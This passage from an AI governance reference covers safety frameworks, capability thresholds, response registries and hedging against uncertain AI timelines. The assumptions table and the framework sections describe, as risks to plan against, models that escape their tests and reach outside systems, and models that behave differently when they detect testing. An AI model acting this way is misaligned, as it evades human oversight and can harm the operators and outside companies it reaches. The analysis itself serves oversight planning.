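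Some safeguards take less time to put in place. A company can restrict access quickly and loosen the restriction later. When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. But this protects only against misuse by customers, and it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing.

The fifth assumption held in 2025 for the risk of AI helping people make weapons, because Anthropic had its protections ready. It looks weakest for theft by states, because the safeguards may take longer to put in place than any likely warning would allow.

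### A plan for each assumption

The table below applies the remaining steps of assumption-based planning to the five assumptions. The analysis is this reference's own, and the warning times are rough judgments based on the events above.

| Assumption | Signpost | Warning time | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can measure the ability | Reasonable ways of scoring a test put the same model on both sides of the threshold | Months, if simple tests stop being informative before the danger is real | Start slow, realistic trials before simple tests stop being informative | Treat the threshold as reached once nobody can rule it out |
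| The model stays inside the test | Any attempt to reach an outside system, even a failed one, at any developer | Hours, or none | Cut test machines off from other networks, and pay outsiders to look for holes | A team on duty that can stop every test at once, with contacts at companies that could be hit |
| Tests show what the model will do in use | The model behaves differently when testers disguise the test | Unknown, and possibly none | Build tests from real tasks, and avoid training away alarming written reasoning | Require human approval for dangerous actions, however well the model tests |
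| A developer will stop alone | A developer weakens its promise to pause, or a rival releases a model without similar safeguards | Weeks to months | Support laws that bind every developer, and outside checks that a rival has really stopped | Decide in advance which work stops first and what evidence would allow it to restart |
| Safeguards will be ready in time | The expected finish date falls after the earliest plausible date for the threshold | About seven months in cybersecurity in 2026 | Start work at least two thresholds ahead | Be ready to limit the model to a few vetted users |

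Competition could weaken several of these assumptions at once, because it gives developers less time for testing, makes stopping more expensive, and shortens the time between thresholds. A rival's surprise release, for example, could weaken the first, fourth and fifth assumptions in the same month. Several of the hedges also reduce sales, so a developer might cancel them just when it needs them. In a price war, a developer would be more likely to keep human approval and a team on duty than a promise to stop, because the first two slow it down less.

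### Were the responses prepared?

In May 2025, Anthropic's trigger led the company to carry out a response it had prepared. It had said what it would do, published its plans for the safeguards months earlier, and acted when it could no longer argue that the risk was low.

Anthropic had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would develop a case showing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had already promised to do for future models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework removed the threshold and the promise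 attached to it.

Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite for about a year, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold because a model was close to it. But he acknowledges that the old policy distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, though an outsider would find this hard to check.

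This is a general problem with triggers that one organisation sets, measures and acts on. The more burdensome the required response, the stronger the organisation's reason not to conclude that the trigger has been met. Anthropic reduced that burden so that it could be franker in its Risk Reports. The alternative is to have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic's policy now requires outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk, or if the independent trust asks for a review.

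Some triggers deserve to be changed as people learn more about AI systems. Anthropic once planned to add safeguards when models could copy themselves and operate independently, then concluded that the capability level it had chosen would not require those safeguards. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines the commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared deceptive, and argues that companies should pause because models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list. But people in 2020 knew much less about these systems. A developer that changes a threshold could publish results under both the old and new thresholds for a year, so that readers can see whether the change altered any decision.

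OpenAI had prepared part of its response to Astra in advance. Its framework had named the Critical level and required safeguards during development, and the company slowed down when it saw early evidence. The framework gave less guidance on how good the safeguards had to be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had argued in 2025 that the framework didn't state a level of assurance and therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

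The responses to the escapes look mostly improvised. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident. In September, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it hadn't said what evidence would give it that confidence. Without a test for restarting, neither the staff nor the public can tell whether training resumed because the problem was solved or because the pause had become too expensive.

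Government frameworks leave a similar gap. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared four from the United States, China and the European Union. All can adapt, but none specifies what information would lead to a change. The researchers don't think this is necessarily a defect, since detailed rules can't foresee every contingency. They also warn that when risks spread quickly, a government may not understand the danger well until it is too late to act effectively. A review trigger could be a reasonable compromise, because officials would have to look at the evidence by a set date but could still choose their response.

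### What the frameworks have achieved

The strongest evidence for the frameworks is the work they have prompted. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) without something very similar to its policy. Many departments had to cooperate, including some with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure that the risk of models helping people with weapons deserved so much of their effort. He is an insider, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy, but he is frank about what went badly.

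He thinks security work was a mixed success. The policy led to more investment, but Anthropic concentrated on protecting model weights and may have neglected ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated employees. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude such employees. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that impossible ones distort planning.

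There is a good argument for a company setting only goals it can achieve, but it will then usually meet them, and readers may take that as a sign that the risk is low. The Thames planners chose wall heights based on how much protection London needed. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are also based on what is needed, but its own plan is based on what the company can manage. Readers of its reports need to look at how far the plan differs from the recommendations.

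The frameworks also made the failures of 2026 easier to see. Because OpenAI had named a Critical level in advance, outsiders could tell that Astra was more than a routine release. Critics can work out when Anthropic dropped each promise because the company kept a record of its policy changes. A company with no framework could have made the same decisions without giving anyone a standard to judge them by.

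### A registry of responses

Each framework deals mainly with one company's models, but in July the harm reached a company that had no part in the test. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and assume that prevention will work. Nobody has agreed who should do what when it fails. The paper cites robust decision making as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts.

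Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. It would work in four stages:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, for example that a model copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself.
2. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside.
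3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
4. The participants practise, and lessons from exercises and real incidents go back into the scenarios.

Suppose a developer's plan for an escaped model relies on a cloud company shutting down the affected computers within an hour, but the cloud company's plan allows a day to check that the request is genuine. Each plan looks sensible alone, but someone who reads both can spot the conflict before an incident, and the two companies can agree on a faster check.

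Other fields have similar arrangements. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for describing accidents. Mengesha accepts that such arrangements are harder to make for AI, because its harms don't fit neatly into categories and may develop faster than institutions can learn.

Companies have reasons not to take part, since a filed plan exposes their weaknesses and limits their freedom, while most of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

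Such a bond would have to be large. If a pause costs a company $200 million and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone would discover its failure to pause, pausing is cheaper only if the bond exceeds $400 million. The bond would also recreate the pressure that Karnofsky described, because a company that would lose that much for ignoring a trigger has a strong reason to conclude that the trigger was never met. The registry would therefore need outside measurements as well as bonds.

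Mengesha recognises several other ways this could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file plans they can't carry out, and everyone might feel safer just because the plans exist. Rivals and governments will be reluctant to share sensitive information, so some filings would have to stay restricted. Without enforcement, nobody can guarantee that a company will follow its plan. Mengesha still argues that even partial coordination, started soon, is better than waiting for a perfect system.

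That seems right for accidents, where everyone involved wants the damage to stop and mainly lacks information. It is less convincing for the decision to pause. Mengesha cites experiments in which players stopped cooperating to avoid a disaster when they didn't know the threshold that would trigger it. Companies can learn from a registry what their rivals intend to do once a threshold is reached, but not where the threshold is. The Colorado River states could read each other's positions for years and still failed to agree on who should take less water.

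A first version could therefore focus on escapes and break-ins. According to Mengesha, it would need at least a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. Developers could start with the July incidents and ask each company whom it would call, how quickly it could stop every copy of a model, and who would tell the victim.

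## How can AI strategy hedge between early and late arrival of transformative AI?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many plans depend on when it will arrive, though some, such as whom a company will call after a break-in, do not. A university that starts a doctoral programme in AI safety in 2026 will produce its first graduates in about 2031. They could be very useful if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but they would still be students if it arrives in 2029.

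### Forecasts twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two forecasters' dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date is mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050.

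These forecasts are about different events. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists. An AI could replace a company's programmers years before it could outperform most tax lawyers, editors and diplomats.

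The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts are instead now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, according to a later update from the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026.

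Both forecasts could therefore be right. If AI automates coding in 2028 but can't do most other office work until 2050, software will change quickly while much of the economy changes slowly. Planners who prepare only for early arrival or only for late arrival could be unprepared for this outcome.

The summer update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Its simplest calculation shows how much those dates depend on how far AI already speeds up engineers, which is disputed. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But a METR study found speeds of only 1.04 to 1.2 times normal, though METR thought its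 figures were too low. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

The group got similar dates when it extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete and the revenue of the leading AI company, which it found somewhat encouraging. But the three methods aren't fully independent, because the same few people chose the numbers for all of them, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

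80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found none especially reliable, so their forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI before 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, so a planner who fully trusted the panel's best expert would still be very unsure of the date.

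### What pays off, and when?

Some work is useful only if AI arrives early, and some only if it arrives late. The judgments in this table are rough.

| Work | If AI arrives within about five years | If it arrives in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques that fit only today's models | Useful | Probably out of date |
| Briefing the officials now in office | Useful | Most will have left |
| Doctoral programmes and new research fields | Too late for most of the benefit | Useful |
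| A new international institution | Unlikely to be ready | Useful |
| Stronger computer security and detection of new diseases | Useful | Useful |
| Independent testing of AI systems | Useful | Useful, if the tests keep up |

A Canadian exercise matched responses to possible futures in more detail. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. If progress stalled, governments could promote the use of AI and strengthen their cyber defences. If AI became more advanced but fell short of AGI, they could manage the disruption and coordinate regulation. The other three scenarios involved superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the main response to each was some form of international cooperation.

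Countries usually take years to negotiate an agreement, but they would need one most if transformative AI arrived early, which would leave them the least time to negotiate. They can still do a small part of the work in advance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that if the leading AI powers won't cooperate now, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later.

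The slowest scenario is also disruptive. Even if AI stopped improving in 2026, they expect unprecedented change as businesses and governments put existing systems to use. Planners who are confident that superintelligence is far away still have reason to work on cyber defence.

### Splitting the effort

A planner with a fixed budget has to choose between these kinds of work. Suppose a group could put all its effort into preparing for early arrival, all of it into late arrival, or half into each, with these invented scores:

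| Effort | Score if AI arrives early | Score if AI arrives late | Average if early arrival is 20% likely | If 50% likely | If 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on early arrival | 60 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| All on late arrival | 5 | 70 | 57 | 37.5 | 18 |
| Split | 40 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 42 |

Let p be the probability of early arrival. The expected scores are:

All on early arrival: 60p + 10(1 − p)

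All on late arrival: 5p + 70(1 − p)

Split: 40p + 50(1 − p)

The split beats late work when p is above about 36 percent and beats early work when p is below about 67 percent. Its largest regret is 20 points, compared with 60 for early work and 55 for late work.

The split does this well only because of diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of the effort on each problem does more good than the second. Without diminishing returns, the split would score 32.5 if AI arrived early and 40 if it arrived late. Its expected score would always be halfway between those of the other two plans, so it could tie with them, when p is about 52 percent, but never beat the better one. A planner who wanted to limit regret might still choose it.

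Many people with firm views give probabilities outside the range from 36 to 67 percent. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the AI Futures Project's summer update, gives an automated coder an 80 percent chance of arriving by January 2035. The institute's median expert gives AGI less than a 20 percent chance of arriving by then. If each regarded their own event as the one that matters, Halstead should prepare only for early arrival and the median expert only for late arrival. A planner who trusted them equally would have a probability near 50 percent and should split preparations between the two.

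### Keeping the option to move

Being able to change course doesn't by itself favour splitting, because it helps a group whatever work it started with. Suppose there are no diminishing returns, but a signpost shows halfway through which future is coming, and the group then puts all its remaining effort into the right work. A group that started with early work would score 60 if transformative AI arrives early and 40 if it arrives late. One that started with late work would score about 33 if it arrives early and 70 if it arrives late, and one that started with a split would again score exactly halfway between the other two in each case.

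Splitting can be the best choice when the organisation couldn't make the move without it. Doubling the size of a team is often easier than creating one in a crisis, when every competitor wants to hire the same people. Suppose the specialists in the example can't switch but the group with two teams can. The split then scores about 46 if AI arrives early and 55 if it arrives late, and it is the best choice when the probability of early arrival is between about 27 and 77 percent.

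The benefit depends on the signpost appearing early enough. If only a fifth of the effort is left when it appears, the range shrinks to between about 42 and 62 percent. A false alarm could also send everyone to the wrong team.

### Should every group hedge?

The calculations so far cover a single group, but many organisations work on AI strategy, and some are much better placed for one future than the other. Suppose a team of security engineers could add 60 points by preparing for early arrival or 20 by preparing for late arrival, while a university could add 10 or 70, and that preparation helps only if AI arrives at the time it was meant for. If each divided its effort evenly, their combined score would be 35 if AI arrived early and 45 if it arrived late. If each did only what it was better at, the combined score would be 60 if AI arrived early and 70 if it arrived late.

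In this case, specialising works better whether transformative AI arrives early or late, so the two groups don't have to agree on a forecast. Diminishing returns would reduce the advantage, but a university that can't retrain its professors as security engineers still has a good reason to specialise.

A field can therefore be well hedged even if none of its members is, and badly exposed even if each member's choice is sensible on its own. Suppose four teams all think early arrival is 40 percent likely. In either future, the first team that prepared for it adds 30 points to the field's score, the second 15, the third 5 and the fourth nothing. If all four prepare for late arrival because it is more likely, the field's expected score is 30, compared with 45 if two prepare for each future.

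A team should therefore consider how neglected each scenario is as well as how likely it is. If three teams already work on late arrival and a fourth would add nothing, the fourth would do more good working on early arrival, even if it thought early arrival was only 10 percent likely.

Funders are in the best position to hedge for the whole field because they can see many organisations' plans. But a funder would undo the hedge if it moved all its grants after each new forecast, since groups that specialise in the less likely future would lose their funding whenever that future looked slightly less likely.

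### Resilience in either future

Another approach is to prefer work that helps whether transformative AI arrives early or late, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations, partly because this could create a single point of failure, and could do serious damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

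Kokotajlo and Lifland hold a very different view. They helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and progress accelerates. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides still support more transparency and auditing, and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. These measures would be a good place to start because people don't have to agree first on when transformative AI will arrive.

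Resilience may not be enough if transformative AI arrives early. Better computer security helps against many kinds of attack, but someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can reasonably doubt that any defence built by then would hold against it. For that person, resilience is worth adding to efforts to slow development or make the AI systems themselves safe, but it can't adequately replace them.

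RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to get through the transition to AGI safely, whatever course the transition takes. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. It would not try to win the race to AGI or restrict the pace of progress.

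This strategy seems robust to when AGI arrives, but it depends on other assumptions. If the first country to build AGI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage, its rivals might not be able to outlast it. The strategy also deals mainly with conflict between states. If the greatest danger were AI that nobody could control, a country could be well protected against its enemies and still be unprepared.

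In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. He distinguishes the sprint to develop advanced AI from the marathon of using it. Countries using AI benefit from it but also suffer losses from accidents, misuse and unrest, so the winner is the one with the largest net benefit. In his example, the runner-up in the sprint starts the marathon later but eventually overtakes the winner because its losses are 5 percent lower.

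The result depends heavily on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, the leader starts five years before the runner-up, and the runner-up's costs are 5 percent lower. If the leader's costs are 98 a year, it keeps 2 a year and is 10 ahead when the runner-up starts. The runner-up's costs are 93.1, so it keeps 6.9 a year and overtakes the leader in just over two years. But if the leader's costs are only 20 a year, it builds up a lead of 400, and the runner-up, gaining just 1 a year, would need 400 years to catch up.

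Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI's costs are small. His example assumes that the runner-up will get the same benefits, but a leader might use its head start to prevent this. His argument is strongest for countries that aren't in the sprint. They may suffer from other countries' accidents, they can learn from the leaders' mistakes, and they have no huge development costs to recover. They also have little influence over the sprint, which is another reason for them to specialise in resilience.

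Some proposed hedges could increase the danger. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that countries deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. If a country wrongly believed that its rival was close to superintelligence, a policy of sabotage could start a conflict years before either had an AI project dangerous enough to justify an attack. A mistake about the date would be much less dangerous under a policy of resilience.

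Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for goals that people with different forecasts can share. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to live alongside it that leaves people with meaningful control, and enough stability between rival powers to build such an arrangement. Yuan's (2026) introduction for Chinese readers, which has the same title, highlights the report's emphasis on keeping options open and its view that the United States and China share an interest in keeping the power to determine their own futures. Shared goals like these could help negotiators begin, but they don't determine how much either country should spend this year or what it should give up.

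### Rehearsing the day after

RAND also runs exercises in which people respond to an imagined AI crisis. Girven reported on RAND's AGI blog that nine scenarios had been run 52 times, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. Each run lasts about two hours, so the average run had around 13 players. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

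Each scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is meant to be both a crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. The paper describes six runs of one called "Two Moonshots". Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have passed a threshold for AGI and wanted the government's support. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the players advised the president on how to respond.

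The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. It also depended on whether they expected the first country to get AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

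This shows that the date is only one of the load-bearing assumptions. Two officials who both expect AGI in 2030 could recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the first-mover advantage. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such an advantage quickly and to check companies' technical claims. A small office with these skills would be useful whether AGI arrived early or late, and the government would have trouble creating one during a crisis.

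The exercises are better at finding such gaps than at showing which policy works, because the players argue about what they would do but nobody can observe whether it would have succeeded. RAND could learn more by giving similar groups the same crisis with different amounts of time, then comparing their advice.

### What would tell the futures apart?

To know when to shift effort, planners need observations that would differ between the two futures. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 attempt to find some. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that could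 be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best signpost questions was whether independent evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities in AI systems by 2030. But the participants expected the answer to one of their top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between their estimates, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

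The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including extinction, major population decline and very low well-being, the sceptics said 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the harm might come, and a sceptic could, without contradiction, support work that takes decades to produce results.

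The most useful signposts of early arrival are probably in AI research itself. On Kokotajlo's estimates, AI would make engineers about six times as fast by the summer of 2027. If the gain doubled every 15 months instead of every five months, they would be less than three times as fast by then, and an automated coder would arrive at about the end of 2031. These two paths could be told apart within a year if somebody measured engineers' speed well.

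Estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers currently differ more between measurement methods than between the early and late paths. METR's study found that AI made engineers at most 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's own staff estimated four times as fast in an April 2026 survey. Planners who compared METR's result this year with a staff survey next year would see a large apparent acceleration even if nothing had changed. They should use the same method each time, preferably one that measures work instead of asking people for their impressions.

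Task length is another signpost. The institute's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, expects this by 2028, and the public expects it by 2037. The experts also predicted that the task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of one of Anthropic's models. This suggests the experts were too cautious about software, though not necessarily about other occupations.

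| Observation | What it would suggest | What could mislead planners |
|---|---|---|
| By summer 2027, AI makes software engineers about six times as fast | An automated coder around 2028 | Staff overestimate how much AI helps them |
| AI reliably completes eight-hour software tasks by 2028 | Faster progress than the median expert expected | Models cheat, or the tests contain too few long tasks |
| Coding becomes automated, but other office work changes little for several years | A long gap between an automated coder and AGI | Companies may be slow to adopt AI that already works |
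| AI does better than professionals in many unrelated occupations | AGI well before 2050 | Tests may omit the hardest parts of the job |

Published forecasts make poor triggers for changing a plan. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved by more than a year in three months. A group that reassigned its staff at each change of direction would have done so twice in about two years and might not have finished any projects.

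Waiting may not reduce the uncertainty either. When a reader asked whether another year of data would help, the AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could easily increase. If AI seems to be arriving later, the forecast spreads over more years. In another reply, the AI Futures Project attributes part of the gap between its two main forecasters to "a pure vibes-level difference", rather than to data, over how soon coding agents will be good enough.

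Moving effort in stages would therefore be safer. A group could agree to shift a tenth of its staff if one measurement passed its threshold, and more if a different kind of evidence supported the same conclusion. The group would lose some time if AI advanced very quickly, but a single bad measurement could not overturn its whole plan.

### Could robust decision making help?

Analysts could test such rules with robust decision making. A project proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 suggests using the method for AI governance, either with free software that think tanks adapt themselves or through a consultancy that builds models for them. Either way, think tanks could test their policies in tens of thousands of futures.

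One of the proposal's examples is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The outcome could depend on whether China blockades or invades the island, whether the chip factories survive, how many chips the United States has stockpiled, and whether its government will listen to advice.

The proposal's author knew of nobody doing this work for AI governance, and no published study seems to have applied the full method to AI strategy. A RAND report comes fairly close, with a mathematical model of the race to AGI. In the model, countries decide whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits of being first against risks such as losing control of the AI or going to war. Policymakers can use the model to compare strategies, but the report apparently doesn't use robust decision making.

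The AI Futures Project's model already provides part of what robust decision making needs. It calculates arrival dates from numbers that users can change, and it can estimate how limits on computing power would affect those dates. The forecasters combine the model's results into a probability for each date. Analysts using robust decision making would keep the individual runs and identify those in which a plan fails. They might find, for example, that a split budget fails mainly when an automated coder arrives before 2029 and AGI follows within a year.

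The other part is much harder. On the Colorado River, analysts had a century of flow records and a reservoir model that the states already used. Nobody has comparable data on how much an extra year of safety research reduces the risk from AI, so the scores in a model of AI strategy would be guesses. Analysts could still learn which guesses affect which plan is best.

A shared model could also weaken the field's hedge. According to the proposal, if several think tanks based their plans on the same software, a mistake in it could make them all fail together. The proposal also describes two other possible problems: the think tanks may lack the staff and time to use the software, and governments may keep some signposts secret until it is too late to prepare.

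A small trial would be a cheap way to find out. A funder could ask two teams to independently model the same decision, such as how to divide next year's grants among work suited to early arrival, work suited to late arrival and work useful in both cases. If both teams found that the choice depended mainly on how quickly AGI follows an automated coder, the funder would know what to watch. If they disagreed because one had assumed that governments could enforce a pause, the funder would have a load-bearing assumption to examine before spending the money.
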